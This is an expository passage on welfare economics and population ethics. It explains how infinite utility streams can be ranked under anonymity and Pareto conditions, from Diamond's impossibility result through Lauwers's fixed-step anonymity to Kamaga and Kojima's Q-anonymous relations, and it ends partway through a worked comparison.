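# Fixed-step anonymity: comparing infinite utility streams while keeping strong Pareto

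## The conflict between equal treatment and Pareto, up to 1995

An infinite utility stream is an infinite list of numbers, x = (x₁, x₂, x₃, ...), in which xᵢ stands for the well-being of generation i. Economists use such streams to compare savings plans, climate policies and other choices whose effects continue indefinitely, and moral philosophers use them to ask what utilitarianism implies if the future never ends. Most of the theory concerns two demands. A ranking of streams should treat generations equally, whatever their date, and it should count a gain for any generation as an improvement if nobody loses. These demands are easy to meet together when there are finitely many generations, but they conflict when there are infinitely many. Pivato and Fleurbaey's (2024) survey, *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics*, relates the field's impossibility results mainly to that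 conflict.

Henry Sidgwick held that the date of a person's existence cannot affect the value of their happiness, and in 1928 Frank Ramsey called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". Discounting keeps totals finite by giving each later generation a smaller weight, but it can favour plans that leave later generations with nothing. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, gives the example of a forest. Under one plan, generations spare the forest for n periods at a utility of 0.1 each, fell it over the next n periods at a utility of 1 each, and leave 0 to everyone afterwards. Under the other, every generation cuts sustainably and gets 0.25. With weights that add up to 1, the discounted value of the first plan can reach 0.3025, compared with 0.25 for the second.

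### Streams, rankings and rearrangements

A social welfare relation is an "at least as good as" relation on streams. It is reflexive (every stream is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z). If x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as x, the two streams are equally good. If only the first holds, x is better than y. If neither holds, x and y are unranked. A relation with no unranked pairs is a complete order.

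Under strong Pareto, the sensitivity condition, stream x is better than stream y if no generation is worse off in x and at least one is better off. So (2, 1, 1, 1, ...) is better than (1, 1, 1, 1, ...), even though only one generation gains. Weak Pareto requires x to be ranked above y only when every generation is better off in x, as when (2, 2, 2, ...) is compared with (1, 1, 1, ...).

Equal treatment is defined using permutations. A permutation π is a one-to-one mapping of the positions 1, 2, 3, ... onto themselves. In the rearranged stream, position i receives the value that was at position π(i). For example, exchanging positions 1 and 3 turns (5, 2, 3, 3, 3, ...) into (3, 2, 5, 3, 3, ...). Under finite anonymity, a stream is exactly as good as any stream produced from it by a permutation that, like this one, moves only finitely many generations. Peter Diamond introduced the condition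 in 1965 for exchanges between the first generation and one other, and repeated exchanges of that kind yield every finite rearrangement.

Strong anonymity extends the indifference to all permutations, including those that move infinitely many generations. For example, swapping positions 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on turns (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) into (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). Under strong anonymity the two streams are equally good. Finite anonymity does not require this, because the swaps together move infinitely many generations.

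Anonymity and Pareto do not conflict for finite lists, because a rearrangement leaves the total unchanged and so cannot raise one entry without lowering another. Together they also rank more pairs than Pareto alone. Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams*, considers two lists of n numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1. Pareto alone ranks them with probability 2^(1−n), and Pareto with anonymity ranks them with probability 2/(n+1). For ten generations, the probability rises from about 0.2 per cent to 18 per cent. If the entries can only be 0 or 1, the two conditions together rank every pair by the number of 1s.

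### Why strong anonymity contradicts strong Pareto

Infinite streams may have no finite count of 1s to compare. Let x = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) and y = (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...). The streams differ only at the first position, where x has a 0 and y has a 1, so y is better by strong Pareto.

But y is also a rearrangement of x. Position 1 of y takes its value from position 2 of x, each even position from the next even position, and every later odd position from the odd position before it. In symbols, π(1) = 2, π(2n) = 2n + 2 and π(2n + 1) = 2n − 1, for n = 1, 2, 3, ...

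| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value in x | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Source position in x | 2 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| Value in y | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

π uses each position of x exactly once. Position 2 of x supplies position 1 of y, the later even positions supply the even positions of y, and the odd positions supply the odd positions of y from 3 onwards. So π is a permutation, and by strong anonymity x and y are equally good. No relation can rank y as both better than x and equally good. The proof uses two utility levels and does not assume completeness, so the conflict remains even if the relation leaves other pairs unranked.

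If we cut the streams off after position 8, we can see where the extra 1 comes from. The 0 at position 7 of x has moved past the cut to position 9, and the 1 at position 10 has moved to a position before the cut. The same happens at every later even cut. A finite list can't gain a 1 this way because it has no positions beyond its end.

Replacing strong Pareto with weak Pareto does not remove the conflict if utility levels are finely spaced enough. Lauwers's 2014 overview repeats an example by Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel in which the odd positions hold 1, 1/3, 1/5, ... and the even positions hold 2 − 1/2, 2 − 1/4, 2 − 1/6, ... Under the same permutation, every generation gains. The first goes from 1 to 1.5, the second from 1.5 to 1.75, and the third from 1/3 to 1. The conflict does not depend on the order of time either. In *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying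 Permutation Invariance*, Goodman and Lederman (2024) give the argument for an unordered population, where a permutation can map an infinite set of well-off people onto a proper subset of itself.

### What finite anonymity and Pareto settle together

Finite anonymity avoids the contradiction because a finite permutation leaves everything after some position in place. Combined with strong Pareto, it generates the Suppes-Sen grading principle, under which x is at least as good as y if some finite rearrangement of x gives every generation at least as much as y does.

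Pareto alone does not rank x = (3, 1, 1, 1, ...) against y = (0, 2, 1, 1, ...), because the first generation does better in x and the second does better in y. Exchanging the first two entries of x gives (1, 3, 1, 1, ...), which is higher than y in the first two places and equal to it everywhere else. Finite anonymity makes x as good as this rearrangement, and strong Pareto makes the rearrangement better than y, so x is better than y by transitivity. The same argument works for any pair that the Suppes-Sen principle ranks. Every social welfare relation that satisfies finite anonymity and strong Pareto therefore agrees with the principle on those pairs, though it may rank other pairs too.

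The principle leaves many pairs unranked, including a = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and b = (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). Any finite rearrangement of a coincides with a beyond some position, so it has a 0 at every later even position, where b has a 1. It therefore cannot be at least as high as b everywhere. Likewise, any finite rearrangement of b eventually has a 0 at every odd position, where a has a 1. Yet exchanging neighbours turns a into b and moves each generation's utility only one place. More generally, the principle leaves a pair unranked whenever each stream is ahead of the other at infinitely many positions.

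### Four results about complete orders

Whether a complete order can fill these gaps and still satisfy finite anonymity and strong Pareto depends on what other conditions the order must meet. The literature contains four results on this question that are easy to confuse.

Diamond's theorem of 1965, which he credited to Menahem Yaari, states that no complete order on streams of utilities between 0 and 1 satisfies finite anonymity, strong Pareto and continuity together. Continuity means roughly that tiny changes in a stream cannot overturn a strict ranking. Here the distance between two streams is the largest gap between them at any generation (strictly, the supremum of the gaps). In his overview, Lauwers treats continuity as the weak point of the theorem, because it is a technical condition that depends on the choice of distance. Under a sufficiently fine distance, every order is continuous.

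Basu and Mitra (2003), in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity*, dropped continuity and asked instead for a social welfare function, which gives each stream a real number so that better streams have higher numbers. They proved that no such function satisfies both equal treatment and strong Pareto. The following argument uses only streams of 0s and 1s. Let q₁, q₂, q₃, ... be a list of the rational numbers between 0 and 1. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) have a 1 at position i if qᵢ is below r and a 0 otherwise, and let y(r) be the same stream with its first 0 raised to 1. By strong Pareto, y(r) has a higher number than x(r), so there is an interval between the two values. For any larger real number s, the stream x(s) has infinitely many 1s that x(r) lacks, whereas y(r) has just one. Swapping two entries of y(r), if necessary, moves that extra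 1 to a position where x(s) also has a 1. The swap doesn't change the number of y(r), by equal treatment, so strong Pareto puts y(r) below x(s), and the interval for s lies entirely above the interval for r. The intervals for different real numbers therefore never overlap, and each would contain a different rational number, which is impossible because there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than rationals.

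Weakening Pareto makes an anonymous social welfare function possible for some sets of utility levels, though the conflict between anonymity and strong Pareto remains. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, show that such a function exists exactly when the set of possible utility levels has no subset ordered like the negative and positive integers. The whole numbers 0, 1, 2, ... meet this condition, but the interval from 0 to 1 does not.

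Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete order satisfying finite anonymity and strong Pareto exists if one requires neither a numerical function nor Diamond's continuity. The proof relies on the axiom of choice, which asserts that one can select a member from each of infinitely many sets without giving a rule for the selection. Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, describes another way to obtain such an order. The method compares the two streams' totals at every horizon t and ranks x at least as good as y if the horizons at which x's total is no smaller form a "decisive" set. The decisive sets are given by an ultrafilter, a consistent family that contains, for every set of horizons, either that set or its complement. If no finite set is decisive, the resulting order is complete and satisfies both conditions. For a and b above,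 the total of a is never smaller than that of b, and the two are equal at every even horizon. Whether a is better than b or equally good therefore depends on whether the set of even numbers is decisive, which differs between ultrafilters.

The fourth result is that no such order can be described explicitly. Fleurbaey and Michel conjectured this in 2003, and Zame and Lauwers confirmed it by different methods. In *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (2007), Zame proved that no complete order that satisfies finite anonymity and respects Pareto is measurable or can be described explicitly. Lauwers's paper on non-Ramsey sets, published in a journal in 2010, covers streams of 0s and 1s and uses an intermediate Pareto condition, which requires a strict improvement only when infinitely many generations gain.

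Lauwers's proof starts from an infinite set of positions n₁, n₂, n₃, ... and builds two streams from it. The first has 1s from n₁ up to just before n₂, from n₃ up to just before n₄, and so on; the second has 1s on the stretches between. Suppose a complete order ranks the second stream above the first. Deleting n₁ from the set swaps the streams' roles, so the new second stream is not ranked higher. If the original second stream is not ranked higher, other deletions produce a pair in which the second stream is. Every infinite set of positions therefore has some infinite subsets for which the second stream is better and others for which it is not. The collection of sets for which the second stream is better is thus a non-Ramsey set, and ordinary set theory without the axiom of choice cannot prove that such a set exists.

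In a correction to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen later gave a counterexample to Zame's Theorem 1 but noted that the error doesn't affect the paper's other results. Lauwers's proof doesn't depend on that theorem. A complete order of this kind exists, but nobody can use it to compare two policies, so any usable ranking that satisfies finite anonymity and strong Pareto must leave some pairs unranked.

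### The exchange of 1995

Philosophers approached the conflict differently. In 1991 Mark Nelson argued that utilitarianism cannot distinguish between actions that produce the same infinite total. Peter Vallentyne answered in 1993 that one action is better than another if, from some time on, its cumulative utility stays higher. By this rule 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, ... is better than 3, 3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, ..., because its total is 4 against 12 after four periods, equal after twelve, and higher from then on. Economists had used versions of this overtaking criterion since the 1960s.

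In "Should utilitarians be cautious about an infinite future?" (*Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, 1995), Luc Van Liedekerke argued that Vallentyne's rule violates the impartiality that is central to utilitarianism. In the proof, the cumulative total of stream y is one unit ahead of that of stream x at every date, so the rule ranks y above x, even though x is only a rearrangement of y. The difficulty extends beyond this rule, because a utilitarian who is neutral between all rearrangements cannot even say that things are better when one generation gains and nobody loses. Economists already knew this, as Vallentyne (1994) had noted in *Infinite Utility and Temporal Neutrality*, citing an unpublished 1993 paper by Lauwers and taking an example from Van Liedekerke's forthcoming note.

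In *Infinite utility and Van Liedekerke's impossibility*, Yew-Kwang Ng (1995) replied that the problem is harmless in practice, because the universe and its sentient beings will not last for ever and expected utility is therefore finite. But any positive probability of an endless good future makes the expectation infinite again. Ng's theoretical answer is stronger. He distinguishes weak time-neutrality, which covers finitely many interchanges, from strong time-neutrality, which covers infinitely many, and argues that utilitarians need only the weak kind. Each single interchange makes a difference of zero, but the combined effect of infinitely many zero differences is indeterminate, so indifference to each interchange does not imply indifference to all of them together. With only weak neutrality, utilitarians can keep both Pareto and the overtaking criterion.

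Ng was right that finite anonymity does not imply strong anonymity and that the contradiction needs the strong form. But Ng's distinction depends on whether finitely or infinitely many generations are moved, and some permutations that move infinitely many do not conflict with Pareto. One example is the exchange of neighbours that turns a = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) into b = (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). It can never turn a stream into one that dominates it, because each pair of neighbours keeps its total. Yet Ng's weak neutrality gives no more reason to call a and b equally good than to call x and y equally good.

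The overtaking criterion does not repair this. Vallentyne's strict version leaves a and b unranked, since a's running total is ahead at odd dates and level at even ones. The more permissive version, which requires only that a stream not fall behind from some date on, ranks a above b, and Lauwers's overview describes a preference of that sort as a form of impatience. Both versions leave some other pairs unranked. If one stream repeats 1, 0, 0, 1 forever and the other repeats 0, 1, 1, 0, the first leads after one period, the second leads after three, and the lead keeps alternating. Yet here too, exchanging positions 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on turns one stream into the other. In *Infinite utility* (1997), Lauwers extended anonymity to exchanges like this one, which stay within blocks of a fixed length and are called fixed-step permutations.

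## Lauwers's fixed-step permutations and the test for permissible reorderings, 1997 to 2007

A relation can satisfy finite anonymity and still favour earlier generations. The catching-up criterion, the more permissive form of overtaking, satisfies finite anonymity because a finite rearrangement does not change the running total once all the moved positions have passed. Yet it ranks a = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) above b = (0, 1, 0, 1, ...).

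*Infinite utility* deals with utilitarianism and other finitely additive theories of value, in which the values of finitely many parts add up. Lauwers argued there that finite anonymity is not the right condition for infinite streams, proposed fixed-step anonymity instead, and constructed a criterion that combines it with strong Pareto. Kamaga and Kojima (2009), in *On the leximin and utilitarian overtaking criteria with extended anonymity*, describe this criterion as a variant of catching-up that compares two streams at regular intervals.

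### Reordering within blocks

A permutation π is fixed-step if, for some number k, called its step, it rearranges positions only within the blocks 1 to k, k + 1 to 2k, 2k + 1 to 3k, and so on. In his overview, Lauwers gives the equivalent condition that π maps {1, 2, ..., nk} onto itself for every n. The same k applies to the whole stream, but the rearrangement can differ from block to block. With k = 2, for example, a permutation may swap positions 1 and 2, leave 3 and 4 alone, and swap 5 and 6. Every finite permutation is fixed-step, because a large enough k puts all the positions that move in the first block. Fixed-step anonymity therefore implies finite anonymity.

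The block length also limits each utility to moving at most k − 1 places. Strong anonymity has no such limit, and Lauwers's overview gives an example. In one stream, 99 of every 100 generations have utility 1 and the remaining one has 0. In another, 1 of every 100 has utility 1 and the rest have 0. Both streams contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so some permutation turns one into the other, and strong anonymity makes them equally good. Fixed-step permutations can't do this, because they keep the number of 1s in each block the same. For any k, the first 100k generations include 99k with utility 1 in one stream and k in the other.

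Fixed-step permutations form a group, meaning that they include the identity (the permutation that moves nothing), the inverse of each member, and the result of applying any two members in turn. The identity has step k for every k. The inverse of a permutation with step k undoes the rearrangement block by block, so it also has step k. If two permutations have steps k and m, each block of length km consists of m whole blocks of length k, and also of k whole blocks of length m. Neither permutation moves anything into or out of the longer block, so their combination doesn't either, and it has step km.

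For example, suppose a stream begins p, q, r, s, t, u. Swapping the two entries in each pair (step 2) gives q, p, s, r, u, t. Then swapping the outer entries in each group of three (step 3) gives s, p, q, t, u, r. The utility s has moved from the second group of three to the first, and r from the first to the second, but all six utilities are still in the first six positions.

A fixed-step permutation cannot turn a stream into one that dominates it. Each block holds the same k values after the rearrangement, so its total does not change, whereas if no generation lost and at least one gained, some block's total would rise. Because the permutations form a group, applying several in succession cannot produce a dominating stream either. Fixed-step anonymity is therefore compatible with strong Pareto, a result that Lauwers's overview credits to the 1997 paper.

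### Two comparisons

The permutation that swaps positions 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on has step 2 and turns a into b. By fixed-step anonymity, a and b are equally good.

Together with strong Pareto, the condition also yields strict rankings. Let c = (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, ...), with a 1 at the start of every group of three. We can compare a with c in blocks of six, each containing three 1s in a and two in c.

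| Position in each block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c with positions 3 and 4 swapped | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fixed-step anonymity makes the stream in the last row exactly as good as c. This stream matches a except at the fifth position of each block, where it has a 0 and a has a 1. Strong Pareto therefore ranks a above it, so a is better than c by transitivity.

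Finite anonymity and strong Pareto don't settle either comparison, because each stream has higher utility than the other at infinitely many positions. Stream a has higher utility than c at the third and fifth positions of every block and lower utility at the fourth.

A gain at a single position is enough to rank one stream strictly above another. Lauwers's overview compares (0.2, 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0, ...) with (0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, ...). Swapping neighbours in the second stream gives (0.1, 0, 0.1, 0, ...), which is lower than the first stream at position 1 and equal to it everywhere else.

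Some very regular pairs remain unranked, however. Kamaga and Kojima consider the constant stream (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, ...) and b. Any rearrangement of b still contains both 0s and 1s, so it is above the constant stream at some positions and below it at others. Calling the two equally good because every pair of neighbours totals 1 would mean adding utilities, which neither anonymity nor Pareto requires.

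### Totals at regular intervals

Fleurbaey and Michel (1997), in *Intertemporal equity and the extension of the Ramsey criterion*, classified rankings of infinite consumption paths by the axioms they satisfy. The version they published in 2003 includes a rule, built by Lauwers's method, that adds utilities and satisfies fixed-step anonymity. Asheim, d’Aspremont and Banerjee (2008), in *Generalized time-invariant overtaking*, call it fixed-step catching-up and set it beside the ordinary criterion:

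- Under ordinary catching-up, x is at least as good as y if there is a date m such that x₁ + ... + xₙ ≥ y₁ + ... + yₙ for every n ≥ m.
- Under fixed-step catching-up, x is at least as good as y if there is a number k such that x₁ + ... + xₙₖ ≥ y₁ + ... + yₙₖ for every n = 1, 2, 3, ...

The fixed-step rule requires the inequality only at the dates k, 2k, 3k, and so on. It does not need a separate starting date, because if the inequality holds at multiples of k only after some point, a large enough multiple of k can serve as the step.

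The running totals of a and b show how the two rules differ:

| Date | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total of a | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Total of b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Ordinary catching-up ranks a above b, because a is ahead at every odd date and never behind. With k = 2, the fixed-step rule compares only the even dates, where the totals are equal, so a and b are equally good. Asheim and colleagues object that the ordinary ranking depends on the order of the periods. If we swap the odd and even positions in both streams, a becomes b and b becomes a, and the preference reverses.

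The fixed-step rule also ranks pairs that ordinary catching-up leaves unranked. At odd dates, the larger total alternates between the stream that repeats 1, 0, 0, 1 and the stream that repeats 0, 1, 1, 0, but their totals are equal at every even date, so the rule ranks them as equally good. It also ranks b and the constant stream of halves as equally good. Ordinary catching-up ranks the halves higher, because their total is larger at every odd date and equal at every even date.

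The rule satisfies fixed-step anonymity because a permutation with step k leaves the total at every multiple of k unchanged. It satisfies strong Pareto because a dominating stream stays ahead from the first gain onwards, and every k has multiples after that date. It is transitive because if x is never behind y at multiples of k, and y is never behind z at multiples of m, then x is never behind z at multiples of km. The permutations form a group for the same reason, since any two steps have a common multiple. Lauwers notes in the overview that any anonymous ranking of finite lists can replace totals, such as leximin, which compares the worst-off generations first and moves to the next worst-off when they are level.

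The rule is still incomplete. Suppose x has a 1 in the first period, 0s in the next two, 1s in the next four, 0s in the next eight, and so on, while y has 0s where x has 1s and vice versa. The lead alternates between x and y, lasting longer each time. For any k, x leads at some multiples of k and y leads at others, so the rule does not rank the two streams.

Kamaga and Kojima show that no relation can satisfy strong Pareto, fixed-step anonymity and strong consistency, their name for the principle behind ordinary catching-up. Strong consistency compares streams x and y by cutting both off after date n and filling the rest with 0s. It makes x better than y if, from some n on, the shortened x is always at least as good as the shortened y, and is better for infinitely many n. The shortened a has one more 1 than the shortened b when n is odd, and the same number when n is even. Finite anonymity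 and strong Pareto rank these shortened streams, so strong consistency makes a better than b, but fixed-step anonymity makes them equally good.

Strong consistency has some appeal, since we are surest of our judgements about finite populations. But here it treats a lead that disappears every second period as a lasting advantage. That lead seems a weaker basis for ranking a and b than the fact that they contain the same utilities in every pair of neighbouring generations.

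### The Mitra-Basu theorem

A relation can be indifferent to fixed-step permutations without violating Pareto. Basu and Mitra (2005), in *On the Existence of Paretian Social Welfare Relations for Infinite Utility Streams*, worked out which sets of permutations allow this, and they published the result in 2007. The answer depends on what happens when one repeats a permutation. Swapping neighbours moves position 1 to 2 and then back to 1. The permutation that brings strong anonymity into conflict with Pareto moves position 1 to 2, then 4, 6, 8 and so on, and never back to 1. A permutation is cyclic if every position returns to its start after finitely many repetitions, though some positions may take longer than others.

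A permutation is permissible for a relation if the relation ranks every stream equally with its rearrangement by that permutation. Demichelis, Mitra and Sorger (2010), in *Intergenerational equity and stationarity*, state the theorem in two parts. If a social welfare relation satisfies strong Pareto, its permissible permutations are all cyclic and form a group. Conversely, for any group of cyclic permutations, some social welfare relation satisfies strong Pareto and has exactly the members of that group as its permissible permutations.

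Mitra and Basu's proof that permissible permutations must be cyclic assumes a rich set of utility levels. In *Ordering infinite utility streams*, Lauwers needs only the levels 0 and 1. Suppose π has an infinite cycle ..., c₋₁, c₀, c₁, c₂, ..., in which π maps each position to the next. Give utility 1 to c₁ and all later positions in the cycle, and utility 0 to every other position. After rearrangement, each position in the cycle takes the value of the next one, so c₀ rises from 0 to 1 and nothing else changes. The rearranged stream is better by strong Pareto, so π is not permissible. A cyclic permutation can't have this effect because it rearranges values only within finite cycles, which keeps each cycle's total the same.

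The group property follows from reflexivity and transitivity. Every stream is as good as itself, so the identity is permissible. If π and σ are permissible, rearranging x by π and then by σ gives an equally good stream at each step, so the combination is permissible. The inverse of π is permissible because it turns x into the stream y that π turns into x, and y and x are equally good.

Proving the converse requires a relation for each group G of cyclic permutations. Under this relation, x is at least as good as y if some member of G turns x into a stream with at least as much utility as y at every position. If G contains only the finite permutations, this is the Suppes-Sen principle. The relation is reflexive because G contains the identity. It is transitive because G also contains the combination of any two of its members. If π turns x into a stream at least as high as y, and σ turns y into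 a stream at least as high as z, then applying π and then σ to x gives a stream at least as high as z.

To prove strong Pareto, suppose x dominates y. Then x is at least as good as y, because G contains the identity permutation. If y were also at least as good as x, some member of G would turn y into a stream at least as high as x in every period. That stream would dominate y, but a cyclic permutation cannot rearrange a stream into one that dominates it. So x is better than y.

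Every member of G is permissible for this relation, because G also contains its inverse. No other permutation is permissible, which we can show with the stream (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...). *Extended anonymity and Paretian relations on infinite utility streams* (Adachi, Cato and Kamaga, 2010) uses the same stream for a similar relation. If a permutation π is permissible, the stream and its rearrangement by π are equally good, so some member of G turns the stream exactly into that rearrangement. Because all the stream's entries differ, only π can do this, so π belongs to G.

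Demichelis and colleagues add that this relation is the least complete one that satisfies strong Pareto and indifference to G, meaning that any other such relation agrees with all its rankings. With the fixed-step permutations as G, it makes exactly the comparisons that follow from fixed-step anonymity and strong Pareto together, including those of a with b and c.

### Why all cyclic permutations cannot be permissible together

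Since each cyclic permutation is harmless on its own, one might hope to be indifferent to all of them. But they do not form a group. Demichelis and colleagues and Lauwers both show this with two permutations, one that swaps positions 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, and one that leaves position 1 alone and swaps 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. Under either permutation, every position returns to its start after at most two repetitions. Applied to b one after the other, they have the following effect:

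| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After swapping 1–2, 3–4, ... | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After then swapping 2–3, 4–5, ... | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If a relation is indifferent to both swaps, transitivity makes the top and bottom streams equally good. But strong Pareto makes the bottom stream better, because it has an extra 1 at position 1. The two swaps combine into the same permutation that proves the conflict between strong anonymity and Pareto, with its infinite cycle through 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on.

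Ng had separated permissible from impermissible reorderings by whether they move finitely or infinitely many generations. Both swaps move infinitely many, and a Paretian relation can be indifferent to either of them, but not to both. The distance that utilities move doesn't distinguish the swaps either, since neither moves any utility more than one place.

Fixed-step anonymity covers the reordering that swaps positions 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, which has step 2. It does not cover the one that swaps 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on, because whatever step we choose, this reordering moves utilities across the end of some block. If we drop generation 1 and renumber the rest, the second reordering becomes the first, so the difference between them depends on where the numbering starts. This is awkward for anyone who also wants stationarity, the condition that adding or removing a first generation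 with the same utility in both streams never changes their ranking.

We can keep both swaps by weakening transitivity. Adachi and colleagues show that if only strict preference has to be transitive, a Paretian relation can be indifferent to every cyclic permutation. In their construction, x is better than y only if it dominates y, and the two are equally good if a cyclic permutation turns one into the other. Then b is as good as a, and a is as good as the bottom stream in the table, yet the bottom stream is better than b. If we rule out such loops, in which a chain of "at least as good as" rankings leads back to its start through a strict preference, the two swaps are again incompatible.

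Basu and Mitra kept full transitivity and argued for the group of fixed-step permutations, one of the groups their theorem allows. They left open whether some larger group of cyclic permutations contains this one.

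## Kamaga and Kojima's Q-anonymous relations and the largest possible anonymity, 2006 to 2010

Fixed-step anonymity and strong Pareto rank two streams only if some rearrangement of one is at least as high as the other at every position. They provide no way to weigh a gain for one generation against a loss for another. Basu and Mitra had proposed a utilitarian relation that does this for finitely many generations. Under it, x is at least as good as y if there is a date n such that the total for the first n generations is at least as large in x as in y, and every later generation has at least as much in x. So (3, 0, 1, 1, 1, ...) is better than (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, ...), because the first two generations have a total of 3 instead of 2 and every later generation has the same in both. But the relation can't rank a = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) against b = (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), because after every date some generations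 have more in a and others have more in b.

Banerjee extended this relation in *On the Extension of the Utilitarian and Suppes–Sen Social Welfare Relations* (2006) by allowing a fixed-step permutation to rearrange x before the comparison. Swapping neighbours turns a into b, so the extended relation ranks them as equally good. Kamaga and Kojima generalised the method in two ways in *Q-anonymous social welfare relations on infinite utility streams* (2007, published in a journal in 2009). They applied it to relations that give priority to the worse-off, and they replaced the fixed-step permutations with any group Q of cyclic permutations that includes all the finite ones. Q-anonymity is indifference to every permutation in Q. This is finite anonymity if Q contains only the finite permutations, and fixed-step anonymity if Q is the fixed-step group.

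### The Q-closure

The construction starts from a rule for comparing finite lists of equal length. The rule must rank a list above any list it dominates, treat rearranged lists as equally good, and keep its ranking when the same number is appended to both lists. Comparing totals meets these requirements, and so does leximin. A third example is the generalised Lorenz rule, which compares the worst-off generation in each list, then the total of the two worst-off, then the total of the three worst-off, and so on up to the whole list. One list is at least as good as another only if it is at least as high in every comparison.

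Kamaga and Kojima extend such a rule to infinite streams as Basu and Mitra did with totals. Stream x is at least as good as y if, for some n, the rule ranks the first n entries of x (the head) at least as high as those of y, and each of the later entries (the tail) is at least as high in x as in y. They also form the Q-closure of this relation, which ranks x at least as high as y when some permutation in Q turns x into a stream that the original relation ranks at least as high as y.

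The closure is transitive because Q is a group and the original relation satisfies permutation invariance, meaning that applying the same permutation to both streams never changes their ranking. This invariance holds because a longer head will contain all the entries that a permutation scatters from the original head. The extra entries in the longer head come from the old tail, where x is nowhere lower than y, so they cannot count against x. Suppose π turns x into a stream at least as good as y, and σ turns y into a stream at least as good as z. By invariance, x rearranged by π and then by σ is at least as good as y rearranged by σ, which is at least as good as z. The combined permutation belongs to Q, so the closure ranks x at least as high as z.

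Strong Pareto depends on the permutations being cyclic. The closure could turn a strict ranking into a tie only if some member of Q turned a stream y into a stream y′ that the original relation ranks above y. Then no generation beyond some date would have less in y′ than in y. A finite cycle only rearranges its values, so if one position in it gains, another loses. Infinitely many gains would therefore require infinitely many losses, but losses can occur only in the head. So only finitely many positions change, and they hold the same values in a different order. Comparing heads long enough to include them all makes y and y′ equally good, so the original relation cannot rank y′ above y.

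### Four theorems

Each of the four theorems adds one condition to strong Pareto and Q-anonymity. All four conditions concern how to treat conflicts between finitely many generations:

- **Pigou-Dalton Equity:** moving utility from a better-off generation to a worse-off one improves the stream, provided the recipient does not end up above the giver. Changing (1, 5) to (2, 4) is an improvement if everyone else stays the same.
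- **Hammond Equity:** the stream improves if the worse-off of two generations gains and the better-off loses, whatever the amounts, provided the first does not end up above the second. Changing (1, 9) to (2, 3) is an improvement, even though the total falls from 10 to 5.
- **Incremental Equity:** moving utility from one generation to another leaves the stream equally good. So (1, 5), (3, 3) and (0, 6) are equally good.
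- **Partial Translation Scale Invariance:** if x is at least as good as y and the two are identical beyond some date, this remains true when we add the same stream to both.

The last condition allows a relation to use differences in utility but not levels. Leximin violates it. It ranks (2, 3) above (1, 5), but if we add 4 to the first generation's utility in both lists, it ranks (5, 5) above (6, 3).

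| Condition added to strong Pareto and Q-anonymity | Least relation that satisfies all three |
|---|---|
| Pigou-Dalton Equity | Q-generalised Lorenz |
| Hammond Equity | Q-leximin |
| Incremental Equity | Q-utilitarianism |
| Partial Translation Scale Invariance | Q-utilitarianism |

"Least" means that every relation satisfying the three conditions keeps all the strict rankings and ties of the relation in the table, and may also rank other pairs. Anyone who accepts strong Pareto, Q-anonymity and Hammond Equity must therefore accept every ranking that Q-leximin makes. These conditions require no other rankings, because Q-leximin itself satisfies them.

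The proofs build on earlier theorems for finite anonymity. Walter Bossert, Yves Sprumont and Kotaro Suzumura had shown that any relation satisfying strong Pareto, finite anonymity and Hammond Equity agrees with the leximin relation for heads and tails. If Q-leximin ranks x above y, some permutation in Q turns x into a stream that the leximin relation for heads and tails ranks above y. Q-anonymity makes x as good as that stream, so by transitivity x is better than y.

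Of the two routes to Q-utilitarianism, the one through Partial Translation Scale Invariance is more persuasive. Incremental Equity comes close to assuming the conclusion, because it treats every transfer between two generations as neutral. Partial Translation Scale Invariance is stated without reference to transfers, and someone could accept it just because they doubt that we can compare levels of well-being across generations. Banerjee had used this condition for groups within the fixed-step permutations, and Kamaga and Kojima showed that the result holds for every Q.

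### A worked comparison

Let u = (3, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and v = (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...), and let Q be the fixed-step group. None of the original relations ranks the two streams, because from position 3 onwards each has a 1 wherever the other has a 0. Swapping neighbours in u, a permutation with step 2, removes the conflict:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
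| u after swapping neighbours | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| v | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

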